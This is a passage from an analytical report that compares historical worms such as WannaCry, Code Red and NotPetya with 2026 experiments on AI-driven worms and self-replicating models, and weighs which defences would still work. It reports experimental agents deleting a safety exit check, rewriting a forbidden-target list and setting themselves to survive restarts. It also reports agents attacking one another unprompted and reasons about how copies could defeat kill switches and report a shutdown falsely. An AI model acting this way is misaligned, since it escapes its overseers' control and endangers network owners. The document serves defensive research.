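Sophos's 40 sightings of the original seem inconsistent with the 60 million attacks that, according to Hankins, the kill switch prevented in June 2019 alone. Part of the explanation is that a copy of the original that reaches the domain quits before it attacks anyone, so Sophos's customers would rarely encounter it. Many of the 60 million requests probably came from infected machines restarting. Some may have come from altered copies, which a reply from the domain did not stop.

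Mackenzie suggests that the broken versions of WannaCry offer some protection, because the worm skips machines that already have it. Kryptos Logic, however, concluded from the code that the worm attacks any vulnerable machine, infected or not. If that is right, a machine with a harmless copy could still catch a harmful one.

### Code Red II

Code Red II, the unrelated worm that used the same weakness from 4 August 2001, did not flood any website, so it had no target that defenders could move. It also survived a restart and left a back door, a hidden way for outsiders to run any program on the machine. Restarting and patching had been enough to deal with the original worm. For Code Red II, according to CAIDA's *Code-Red Worms*, owners had to patch the machine and then remove the worm, for which Microsoft provided a tool.

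There is weak evidence that living only in memory did not hold Code Red back. Its successor, Code Red II, did not have this limitation, yet CAIDA saw no increase in the number of machines probing its network after 4 August. CAIDA had not expected one, because both worms depended on the same vulnerable servers. The evidence is weak because Code Red II sent most of its probes to addresses near the infected machine, where CAIDA's monitors could not see them. But it agrees with Slammer's spread, which reached nearly all the worm's potential victims even though a restart would have erased it.

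The change mattered more after infection. An owner who restarted a server and saw it running normally might have thought the problem was over, but the back door stayed open to anyone who found it.

Code Red II also had a fixed limit, as its author had programmed it to shut down on 1 October 2001. CAIDA noticed no significant change in either worm's activity between August and that date, so the built-in shutdown did more to end Code Red II than the preceding weeks of patching and cleaning.

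### The delay of human authors

These worms changed only when a person wrote and released a new version. That took a week for Code Red's seed and about 35 hours for WannaCry's domain. WannaCry's early doubling time was about 1.2 hours, so 35 hours would have allowed 29 doublings if the worm had not run out of hosts first. Defenders spent those hours patching, disconnecting machines and telling others about the domain check.

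Often the flaws were never corrected. Code Red's flood failed on 20 July 2001, yet the worm that returned on 1 August still contained the old White House address. Kryptos Logic thought WannaCry's creators had "all but abandoned the attack" within two weeks, and other people seem to have made the later versions. Mackenzie also thinks so, because the changes look like they were made by someone without the original source code.

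Containment therefore depended on slow or indifferent authors as well as on mistakes in the code. Registering WannaCry's domain would have helped much less if a new version with a different domain had appeared within the hour, and more had followed. Defenders might still have kept up for a while, since Suiche needed only a minute once he had a copy, but someone would first have had to obtain a copy of each version.

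Conficker's author did keep responding. The worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, although Microsoft had released a patch four weeks earlier. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Each infected machine generated a list of 250 domain names a day and tried to contact them for instructions. The author needed to register only one to take control of the machines.

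The worm's code contained the method for generating the names, so a coalition of software companies, researchers and domain registries worked out each day's list in advance and blocked it. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) gives the history from the viewpoint of ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. Microsoft announced the coalition on 12 February 2009 and received reports of a new version eight days later. The defenders soon faced a version that would generate 50,000 names a day across 110 top-level domains, such as .com and the national endings. Piscitello treats it as the version reported in February, while Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) dates its discovery to 4 March. Either way, the worm's author responded within three weeks of the coalition's announcement.

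Even this author gave the defenders time, because the new version's code fixed 1 April as the date it would start using the longer list. That left them about four weeks to recruit registries in more than 100 countries. Some national registries refused to block domain names without a court order, but the coalition still blocked most of the names. Piscitello concedes that this defence does not scale, because the author can add names far more easily than defenders can add registries. The new version also let infected machines pass files directly to one another, which made the domains less important.

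The coalition considers keeping the worm's author from controlling the infected machines its greatest success. That judgement comes largely from the defenders themselves, since the Rendon Group based its study on interviews with 15 of them and let them review the draft. Nobody knows what the author intended, so it is unclear what harm the blocking prevented. The author still moved nearly a million machines to a newer version, and the worm remained on millions of computers in 2010.

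### What the kill switch was worth

WannaCry spread for about seven hours before Hutchins registered the domain. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research centre GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that it caused roughly $1 billion in damage, with a credible range up to $4 billion. They think a worst-case version could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

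Even the figures for the actual damage are rough. Halstead and Righetti get the upper figure by multiplying 230,000 infections by $17,000, their estimate of what each NotPetya infection cost. For the lower figure, they take the £6 million in losses that a study found at English hospitals and scale it up to the whole world. They say they do not have much confidence in the result.

They estimate the worst case in four ways.

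| Method | Main assumptions | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Extend WannaCry's early growth | No kill switch, no patched machines, infections double every 1.2 hours | $6 billion after 2 more hours, $3.9 trillion after 13 |
| Scale up Ukraine's losses from NotPetya | The whole world loses 0.5 per cent of its output | $408 billion |
| Scale up the share of Ukraine's computers that NotPetya destroyed | 5 per cent of 2 billion computers, at $500 each | $25 billion |
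| Use scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's | Malware sent by email encrypts 30 million computers or more | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The third result contains an error, because 100 million computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion. Halstead and Righetti consider the first method's higher figures unrealistic because growth would have slowed as the worm ran out of hosts, and defenders would have had more time to respond. Damage also doesn't rise in proportion to infections, since a company may have to stop work when a tenth of its computers are down, and losing the rest adds less. They therefore give most weight to the Lloyd's scenarios. For a worm released today, they use a range of $10 billion to about $150 billion, and note that security has improved since 2017.

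None of the four methods isolates the effect of the kill switch. The first assumes that nobody had installed Microsoft's patch, and the others are based on different malware. The $100 billion is an estimate for a much worse worm than WannaCry, and the kill switch accounts for only part of the difference between the two.

A narrower estimate counts only the machines that WannaCry entered after the registration, which Kryptos Logic put at 2 to 3 million in the first two weeks. At $4,000 to $17,000 per machine, the range Halstead and Righetti use for WannaCry, encrypting them would have caused $8 billion to $51 billion in damage. The true figure could be higher, because most of those machines would also have infected others, or lower, for the reasons that make the first method unrealistic. Kryptos Logic guessed that the damage without the kill switch could have reached tens of billions of dollars,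 but it ran the sinkhole, so it had an interest in a large number.

The cost per machine depends on how many machines the worm encrypted before the registration, which is also disputed. Kryptos Logic first estimated a few hundred thousand. It later testified to Congress that WannaCry might have affected 1 to 2 million systems by then. If so, $1 billion in damage is only $500 to $1,000 per machine, and encrypting another 2 to 3 million would have added $1 billion to $3 billion. The kill switch clearly prevented a great deal of damage, but the available estimates of how much differ by a factor of about 50.

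### NotPetya and the choice of cases

NotPetya had no flaw that outsiders could use to stop it everywhere. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it caused about $10 billion in damage. The best study they found gives $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, most of it lost revenue at companies that depended on the victims. A cruder calculation from Ukrainian government figures gives $2.6 billion. On either estimate, NotPetya may well have cost more than WannaCry, although about three quarters of its infections were in one country.

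Some NotPetya infections began with the update program for M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax package. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) dates the first signs of this to about 10:30 GMT on 27 June. Because NotPetya also used stolen passwords, one unpatched computer could expose a network even if every other machine was up to date, as Kryptos Logic's *Petya, Dead but Still Dancing* (2017) warned. Paying the ransom could not recover victims' data, because NotPetya had no means of restoring it. Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* (2018) concluded that its purpose was to destroy data.

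Isolation helped some organisations. Microsoft disconnected its Ukrainian operations, according to ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks*. Others acted too slowly. Ukraine's postal service lost 70 per cent of its computers although its staff tried to shut them down, and the shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data. One vital backup server survived only because a power cut in Ghana had taken it offline shortly before the attack. Halstead and Righetti take the postal service and Maersk examples from Andy Greenberg's book *Sandworm*.

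NotPetya was limited mainly because it spread only within local networks, so each outbreak ended when it ran out of machines to infect or somebody cut the connections. This limit was probably deliberate, since Halstead and Righetti think NotPetya's makers wanted to confine the damage to Ukraine. But it was also fixed logic, because no copy could switch to searching more widely. NotPetya and Conficker both suggest that fixed logic helped defenders even when a worm contained no mistake that helped them.

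How often a flaw decides the outcome is harder to say, because the famous cases are not a fair sample. Morris, Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry became famous because they spread widely, and people remember them partly for their flaws. Hardly anyone hears of a worm that a flaw stops on its first day, so the famous cases make flaws look less effective at containing worms than they are. Code Red's first version would be obscure today if nobody had corrected its random-number seed. CAIDA mentions three less familiar worms, WANK in 1989 and Ramen and Lion in 2001, that spread only to a limited extent, but does not say what limited them.

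Accounts of famous outbreaks probably give too much credit to flaws, because there is no lucky discovery to write about when ordinary patching and filtering contain a worm. The recent record is too short to show how much containment the flaws explain. Halstead and Righetti count only two data-destroying worms since 2009 that caused at least $1 billion in damage, WannaCry and NotPetya, and only one of them had a kill switch.

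## What experiments with AI-driven worms have shown

In 2026, three groups of researchers tested whether AI agents could change their approach as they spread, which earlier worms could not do. Guan and colleagues released an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 vulnerable machines, and it took control of an average of 23 in a week. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, measured how often AI agents could break into a server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested whether small models could spread across cheap connected devices such as television boxes. None of the tests included defenders who responded to the attack or let copies search the open internet for victims.

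### A week on a vulnerable network

The 33 machines were virtual and imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. Each had at least one planted weakness, either a known software flaw or a common mistake such as a default password. The software flaws included the Windows flaw that WannaCry had used. The worm relied on an open-weight model, an AI model whose parameters are public and which can therefore run without its developer's servers. The model was small enough to run on a single GPU, the kind of processor that runs most AI models. In each of 15 trials, the researchers started one copy of the worm and left it alone for seven days.

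On average, the copies correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 machines, gained full control of 23.1 (70 per cent of the network) and installed themselves on 20.4 (62 per cent). Guan and colleagues report that the worm took over 73.8 per cent of the network, but that figure is the share of machines taken over among those whose weakness it had identified. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Because copies could alter their own code, the researchers inspected every machine directly instead of relying only on the worm's logs.

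Only 44 per cent of attempts to take over a machine worked. In two thirds of the failures, the model had picked a suitable attack but made mistakes in carrying it out. The worm did better than this rate suggests because other copies tried the same machine again, each with a fresh line of reasoning. Two independent tries at 44 per cent give a 69 per cent chance of at least one success, and three give 82 per cent, but a worm with fixed logic gains much less from trying again.

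Averaged over machines, the worm's success rate was 55 per cent against misconfigurations and weak passwords, and 52 per cent against catalogued software flaws. Success rates were below 50 per cent against websites and against Windows.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm used published information about those flaws and took over the machines in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that can use newly published flaws differs greatly from earlier worms, because V, the number of vulnerable hosts, can rise again during an outbreak.

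### Five days to reach half the machines

The worm needed about five days to reach half the network, while Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of its potential victims in ten minutes. Guan and colleagues say the worm was slow because each target required hundreds of requests to the model.

The number of infected machines rose in a roughly straight line at first, instead of doubling at regular intervals as in earlier outbreaks. This may be partly due to the test set-up, in which all copies shared a pool of 30 GPUs so that the researchers could run 15 experiments at once. Each experiment had enough capacity for about ten requests at a time, so new copies added little reasoning capacity, much as new copies of Slammer had to share the same internet connections.

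This makes the five-day figure hard to apply elsewhere. Guan and colleagues say the worm might spread more slowly if it started with only one machine able to run the model. But a worm that captured more GPUs as it spread would gain capacity, and its growth could speed up.

The shared pool also limits what the main experiments show about stopping the worm. Guan and colleagues write that the worm has no single point of failure, because copies can run the model on captured machines. In the 15 runs, however, each copy passed its requests back through its ancestors to the first infected machine, which forwarded them to the pool. Disconnecting that first machine would presumably have left every copy without a model.

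A separate experiment tested whether the worm could set up its own model for reasoning on the five machines meant to have GPUs. The researchers gave the worm full access to these machines at the start. It set up a working model and launched a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts, compared with 30 of 32 when the new copy did not need its own model.

### Old flaws in a new worm

As a precaution against accidents, each new copy of the prototype tested whether it was running inside the laboratory's virtual machines and quit if it was not. The test gave the wrong answer on two operating systems, so copies quit even when they were inside those machines. On several occasions, the copy that had launched them read the error message, deleted the test from the program on the new machine and tried again successfully.

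WannaCry's copies could not have done anything like this when the domain began to respond. However, the failed copies in the experiment produced an error message that pointed to the cause, whereas WannaCry quit without one.

Copies also rewrote a list of addresses that the researchers had told them not to attack, though nobody had instructed the worm to change its own code. Guan and colleagues had expected that a program with full control of a machine could disable any safeguard on it, so they had put the real containment in the software that runs the virtual machines. No copy could reach it there, and it held throughout.

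In another accident, a mistake in the laboratory's set-up blocked downloads that a copy of the worm needed to install itself on one machine. Its makers had not foreseen the problem, but the copy diagnosed it and found another way to get the files.

The researchers also gave the worm no way to survive a restart or the removal of its program, but in two of the 15 week-long runs, a copy set the machine to start it again automatically. A restart erased Slammer, but it might not have erased these copies. Two runs are too few to call this behaviour typical, and the researchers undid the changes when they found them.

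Copies of the worm skipped machines that other copies already held, so they did not pile up as the Morris worm's had. The model did not work this out for itself; the researchers programmed it into the harness, the ordinary software that gives an AI model its tools, memory and instructions. The worm therefore relied partly on fixed logic too, and that logic had its own mistakes, including the faulty exit check.

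By design, surviving copies can also retake a machine that somebody has cleaned. In their 15 runs, Guan and colleagues did not measure how often this would happen, but a run they left out of their results gives some idea. They had accidentally included a file with administrator passwords for the whole test network, and the copies found the passwords, shared them and spread quickly. After 80 hours the researchers shut the copies down but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again. Passwords for every machine are an unusual advantage, but Code Red and Slammer returned in much the same way through unpatched machines.

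The network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no antivirus software, no active firewall and nobody trying to remove the worm during the main runs. Every machine could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case for defenders. They did not try to hide the worm, so the results do not show whether it could have avoided detection.

### From 6 to 81 per cent

A worm that depends on an AI model can run independently only if it can move the model as well as itself. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks related to self-replication, such as obtaining computing resources and copying a model's files. They found that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of the steps involved and were improving fast.

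In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested hacking and self-replication together for Palisade. They gave an AI agent the address of a vulnerable server and told it to break in and install an AI model and the harness there. An attempt succeeded if the new copy of the model answered requests. The table covers the models that only their developers can run and leaves out attempts in which the model refused the task.

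| Model | Released | Attempts | Working copies | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 | 81 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 | 33 |

Refusals greatly affect the success rates of some models. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. If refusals count as failures, its success rate is 15 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

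Most of the improvement came after the break-in. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in all 37 attempts, but only six of the models it installed worked. Setting up a large AI model on an unfamiliar machine was harder than breaking in, and Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at the setup than Opus 4.5.

The models in the table installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, rather than copies of themselves, because their own files stay on their developers' servers. The rise from 6 to 81 per cent therefore measures how much better Claude models became at installing another developer's model on one easy target.

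Air and colleagues also tested open-weight models that did copy themselves. The best, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts (33 per cent). The much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19 per cent.

In a further test, Qwen3.6-27B spread along a chain of four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one instruction to the copy on the first machine. Each copy then broke into the next machine through a different weakness, installed itself and started the next attack. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it after the third new copy.

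This was about 54 minutes per machine. If every copy had kept finding a new victim at that pace, the number of copies would have doubled every 54 minutes, not much slower than Code Red's 23 to 37 minutes. But the pace depended on each copy having the location of the next machine, and on each machine having a GPU and an easily exploited weakness. A worm would not normally have these advantages. Air and colleagues think finding such machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

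The chain also provides little evidence about reliability. At the model's success rate of one in three, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries. This estimate is rough because the second and third machines had different weaknesses from the one used to measure the success rate.

### Television boxes and a forecast

Few household devices have a GPU that can run a large model. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether AI could spread without such hardware.

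They first split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes, each of which cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the model alone. The model ran, but at 0.39 tokens a second, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. At that speed, an answer of 300 tokens (words or parts of words) would take about 13 minutes. If a worm needed 200 such answers for each target, each one would take it nearly two days. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect a worm of this kind to take days to double in number.

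The researchers set up the television boxes themselves. In another test, a 9-billion-parameter model got an AI model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware.

The test closest to a worm used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) reports that an agent on one computer had to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

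Defenders used to gain time while a worm's human author prepared a new version. When small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones, although nobody had released a new version.

Of the warnings, Zhou and Freeman's forecast attracted the most attention. They estimate that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and that worms built on them may be possible soon after. This assumes that the trend continues and that matching GLM-5.2 in a simplified test would be enough for a worm to spread among real devices. Their prediction that such a worm would be hard to shut down is also untested. Saxton notes that they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

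### Soft targets

The targets in all three studies were easy. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, said the environments in Palisade's tests were "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. In Anthropic's test with eight devices, the machines required no login. Zhou and Freeman accept that this makes the result an upper bound.

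Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each of their servers had one simple weakness and no protective software, and an intruder could find login details for the whole machine inside the web application, which is rare in practice. They answer that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that AI models are getting better at break-ins. That is a fair defence of the copying results, but the 81 per cent rate covers both the break-in and the copying, so it would be lower against a server that was harder to enter.

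Guan and colleagues took the weaknesses in their experiment from official lists of flaws that attackers use and mistakes that companies commonly make. They found that the worm could reason about these realistic weaknesses, but they did not test whether it could find them among well-protected machines.

That omission may matter as much as the missing defenders. Code Red could miss almost every time and still spread because it sent several probes a second. An AI-driven worm that spends hours on each target cannot miss nearly so often. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable in Guan and colleagues' test, and the worm had spent as long on each of the other nine, it would have needed about 50 days instead of five to take over the same number of machines. Copies that gave up quickly on well-protected machines would have lost less time, but no experiment has measured this.

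### The size of the model

The Slammer worm fit into 404 bytes, while the larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as much. Copying the model takes at least 16 minutes over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving so much data across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. One said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present, because it needs too much computing power.

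Air and colleagues reply that companies that run AI models routinely move such files. These companies are also the most likely to have the GPUs a copy needs, so a transfer might stand out less there than the experts suggest.

Guan and colleagues' worm also did not need a model on every machine. A copy on a simple device could send its requests to a machine with a GPU, so the model's size did not limit which machines the worm could infect. But those copies would not function if they lost contact with every machine running the model. Smaller models would reduce this dependence, but Anthropic's results suggest that for now they are slow on cheap devices and make too many mistakes. The objection is strongest for the most capable models and weakens as smaller ones improve.

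### Who starts the worm

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the agents and that the researchers had explicitly told them to spread. Nolan reports that he called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still did not support its headline. Other critics argue that the model in control ran outside the devices, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

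Whether a test shows self-replication depends on where the model runs. If GLM-5.2 ran elsewhere, the test showed a large model installing AI on small devices that could not have continued without it. The same goes for the Claude models that installed Qwen and for the shared pool in Guan and colleagues' main runs. Among these studies, Palisade's chain of four machines most clearly shows a model breaking into a machine and copying itself there, with the copy then doing the same.

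Every agent in the experiments by Air and colleagues had instructions to replicate. That matters much less if the concern is worms, because people also released the Morris worm and its successors, which then spread without further help. Air and colleagues treat this kind of deliberate release separately from the possibility that an AI system starts copying itself on its own initiative, and their experiments bear mainly on deliberate release.

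Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade told The Guardian, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. His forecast concerns what AIs would try to do as well as what they could do, and there is little evidence about what they would try. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025 but recorded no spontaneous attempts. They also cite an experiment by other researchers in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computing cluster and came under pressure in their work.

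AI agents can also launch attacks that nobody asked for. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which three groups of Claude agents had orders to convert the same program into different programming languages. They began to attack one another because their tasks conflicted. The attacks took place on a single virtual machine, however, so the test did not show agents spreading across a network. The experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried in the near future about human attackers who use AI.

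## Which defences adaptive agents would weaken and which would remain

Nobody has yet tested an AI-driven worm against people trying to stop it, so most predictions about past defences depend on the assumptions about the worm behind each defence. Some defences worked because a running copy of the worm could not detect what had gone wrong, or could do nothing about it. An agent that can reason threatens these directly. Other defences work because someone outside the infected machine controls its power, connections or permissions. An agent threatens these only if it can take over that control, for example by obtaining a firewall administrator's password.

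### Exit checks, overload and fixed targets

Defenders can stop a worm by triggering its exit check, as Hutchins did when he registered WannaCry's domain, but only if copies of the worm cannot remove the check. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, copies deleted a faulty safety test that was stopping new copies from running. They did so only a few times, when an error message pointed to the cause.

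A copy that quits as soon as it starts has no time to reason, so another copy that is still running has to make the repair. WannaCry's older copies kept running after the kill-switch domain was registered, and an agent in their place might have noticed that its new copies were failing. If a check stopped every copy at the same moment, none would be left to make the repair.

The Morris worm's copies piled up and could not react to the overload they caused, which exposed the worm. An agent could measure the load and limit its activity. But AI agents also add load, because the model occupies an expensive processor and copies without such a processor keep sending requests to the model. In *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*, a post for the security company Malwarebytes, Arntz (2026) adds that large file transfers and constant communication between devices could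 make such a worm easier to detect.

Agents can be noisy in other ways too. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, recorded one attack in which an agent sent 31,409 requests in a little over two minutes to an upload page that did not exist. Guan and colleagues' worm left regular traces, such as the same login details appearing on machine after machine. They warn that their prototype made no attempt to hide, and nobody has measured how well monitoring would work against one that did.

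Code Red's flood against the White House website failed because every copy of the worm stored one numeric address and could not look up the new one when the site moved. An agent could look up the new address as any visitor does, and a public site cannot keep its address secret. The site's provider could also discard all traffic to the old address because visitors no longer needed it. If the flood followed the site, the provider would have to distinguish attackers from visitors, which is much harder. This is only reasoning, because no experiment has tested an agent against a target that moved.

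### Blocking one port and patching one hole

Networks could stop Slammer by blocking port 1434 because every copy used that port and little else did. The machines in Guan and colleagues' test ran different services with different weaknesses, so blocking one port would have protected only the machines that could not be attacked another way. This is an inference from the design of the test network, since the test did not include filters.

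Filters that look for a pattern in a worm's messages work well only if one signature matches every copy. An agent that writes a new attack for each machine may leave no common pattern. Limiting how many new machines each computer may contact per second would also achieve less, because a worm that spends hours on each target contacts few machines anyway.

Patching one flaw protects a machine only if the worm has no other way in. Suppose 80 machines on a network have at least one weakness. Of these, 60 have flaw A, and 45 of those 60 also have another weakness. If a worm can use only flaw A, patching it reduces V, the number of vulnerable hosts, from 60 to zero. If a worm can use any of the weaknesses, the same patch reduces V from 80 to 65, because it protects only the 15 machines with no other weakness.

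Some weaknesses have no patch. Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the work on Guan and colleagues' worm, gives reused passwords and badly configured databases as examples in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026). The worm identified mistakes of this general kind in 82.6 per cent of attempts, and it identified catalogued software flaws in 80.3 per cent. These figures are good evidence that an agent can use many kinds of weakness, but the researchers did not test the effect of patching a single hole during an outbreak.

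A single patch could still be an important defence against a worm that spreads across the whole internet. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploits" for attacks that need no action by the user, give the attacker extensive control and work against widely used software. WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on leaked elite exploits. The experts and forecasters Halstead and Righetti surveyed broadly agreed that developing such an exploit is much harder than the other steps in building a destructive worm. If an AI-driven worm depended on one elite exploit to travel between organisations, patching the flaw it exploited would confine the worm to networks it had already entered and those with easier weaknesses.

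This advantage shrinks if AI makes elite exploits easier to develop. Halstead and Righetti asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop one within three months. The median expert said 2031 and the median forecaster said 2029. Both answers predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative.

### Restarting a machine

Restarting a computer erases any copy of an agent that exists only in working memory, however capable the agent is. The restart clears the program along with its plans and notes, and a program that is not running cannot respond.

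Slammer had no instructions for storing itself on disk. An agent with full control of a machine could decide to do so, and in two of Guan and colleagues' 15 runs, copies set themselves up to survive a restart. Defenders therefore could not assume that a restart had removed an AI-driven worm, and would have to reinstall the machine's software from a clean source.

A reinstalled machine can be infected again. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) examines how hidden malicious instructions could spread among the AI agents that organisations run for their own work. An agent with access to the backups could damage them, restoring a backup could bring the hidden instructions back, or other infected agents could reinfect the rebuilt one. The analysis is theoretical and concerns a different route of infection, but backups raise the same problem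 for any worm that gains administrator access.

Erasing one copy of a worm does little if others remain, because any of them can reinfect a machine that is still vulnerable. An AI-driven worm may take hours to break into a machine the first time, but a copy that already has the password can return much faster. Restarting every machine at once, with outside connections cut, would remove all copies that exist only in memory. It would also be very disruptive, and one overlooked machine could start the outbreak again, as happened in the run that Guan and colleagues discarded.

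Cleaning infected machines is more promising against AI-driven worms than it was against Slammer, because AI-driven worms spread more slowly. Defenders could have made the Slammer outbreak shrink only by cleaning the average machine within 12 to 14 seconds of infection. For Code Red, they would have had 33 minutes. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to take days to double. If it doubled every two days, defenders would have about 2.9 days to clean the average machine. If a worm doubled every 54 minutes, the pace of the chain of four machines in Palisade's experiment, they would have 78 minutes.

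Defenders at a well-run company could meet a time limit of several days if they noticed the infections and closed the entry point, but owners of cheap TV boxes would seldom do either.

### Measures outside the worm's reach

Isolation works however well a copy can reason, because a machine with no connection cannot send anything to another. The best experimental support comes from Guan and colleagues' laboratory, where the barrier around the network held even though copies disabled safeguards on the machines they controlled. The researchers were testing the worm, not the barrier, so the experiment does not show how much the barrier could withstand. A firewall program on an infected machine would be far less dependable, because a copy with full control of the machine could switch the firewall off.

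Segmentation divides a network into sections and blocks most traffic between them. Guan and colleagues recommend it along with "zero trust", an approach in which systems check all access requests, even those from inside the network. Their test network had neither, so they could not measure the benefit.

A simplified case shows why segmentation can have a large effect. Suppose each infected office computer infects an average of 0.6 other office computers and 0.5 servers, and each infected server infects an average of 0.6 other servers and 0.5 office computers. An outbreak confined to either group would die out, because each infection would lead to only 0.6 more. If the outbreak can spread between the groups, each infection leads to 1.1 more and the outbreak grows. If segmentation blocks four fifths of the infections between the groups, that number falls to 0.7 and the outbreak shrinks.

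Matsuoka does a similar calculation for two groups of AI agents. Combining isolation with controls on what malicious instructions can leave behind reduces the number of new infections per existing one from 1.092 to 0.381. After three rounds, 100 infections would become about 130 at the higher value and about six at the lower. Matsuoka chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures are not estimates of what segmentation would achieve in a real network.

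Revoking credentials works because a stolen password or key is useful only while the system that checks it accepts it. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested this on a small cloud server with a scripted attacker that held a valid key. When the attacker logged in to a decoy service, the decoy raised an alarm and a gateway began refusing the attacker's requests, although the key was still valid. The first refusal came within 303 milliseconds of the login, and a legitimate client then completed all 100 of its requests. An earlier version of the gateway took up to 266 milliseconds. Each time comes from a single measurement, and the attacker could not tamper with the gateway.

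In another test with several AI agents, the gateway cut off three of them 39 to 59 seconds after offering them a fake key, while the others kept their access. Blocking agents individually protects legitimate users, but it is a drawback against a worm because each copy has to give itself away before the gateway blocks it. Administrators would also have to change any passwords that copies had shared.

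Broad patching lowers V for any worm, but it depends on many owners acting in time. Guan and colleagues suggest that organisations use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses first, and remove software they do not need. Papernot expects no complete solution, because people often fail to install fixes that already exist.

Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about giving trusted defenders a four-month head start with powerful AI models before the models became open-weight. The median expert and the median forecaster both thought this would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed about how much, and several doubted that four months would be enough. This is weak evidence because each round had only 17 to 21 respondents.

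Cutting power to a machine stops any copy of the worm on it, along with any AI model running there. Against a worm like Guan and colleagues', defenders could concentrate on the relatively few machines able to run the model, because copies elsewhere depend on them for reasoning. Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm whose model ran on household devices would have no central point to shut off.

Cutting power to stop a worm also harms its victims. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that software weapons can do more lasting damage than physical ones, which run out of fuel and ammunition. A worm does need electricity and processors, but it takes them from organisations that may be unable to switch off for long. Dubber and Lazar therefore recommend non-digital fallbacks for essential services. In one of their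 scenarios, an attacker deletes an election authority's voter records eight days before the vote, a day before staff would have printed them. Printing the records a few days earlier would have left staff with a paper copy.

### Whether a deliberate kill switch would hold

Researchers who build a worm for study might include a kill switch. In a worm with fixed logic, a correctly written switch stops every copy that receives the signal. If the worm is an agent that can edit its own code, a copy can change the switch. The copies that deleted Guan and colleagues' safety test had no instructions to escape control. The test prevented them from completing their task, and a kill switch might do the same. An agent that can change its code can also change what it reports, so a message that a copy has shut down would be weak evidence that it had.

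Even rare failures could defeat a kill switch. Suppose 10,000 copies of a worm are running and one in 1,000 has lost the switch. A shutdown signal would leave ten copies running, and all their descendants would lack the switch. If their number doubled every two days, it would return to 10,000 in about 20 days, and a second signal would have no effect. People produced a similar result with WannaCry by releasing versions without a working exit check.

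Training the model to refuse harmful tasks does not reliably stop a worm either, because whoever runs an open-weight model controls its instructions and the software around it. Guan and colleagues also consider refusals and usage limits on AI companies' services irrelevant to a worm that never uses those services. Such limits could still stop a worm that depended on a company's servers.

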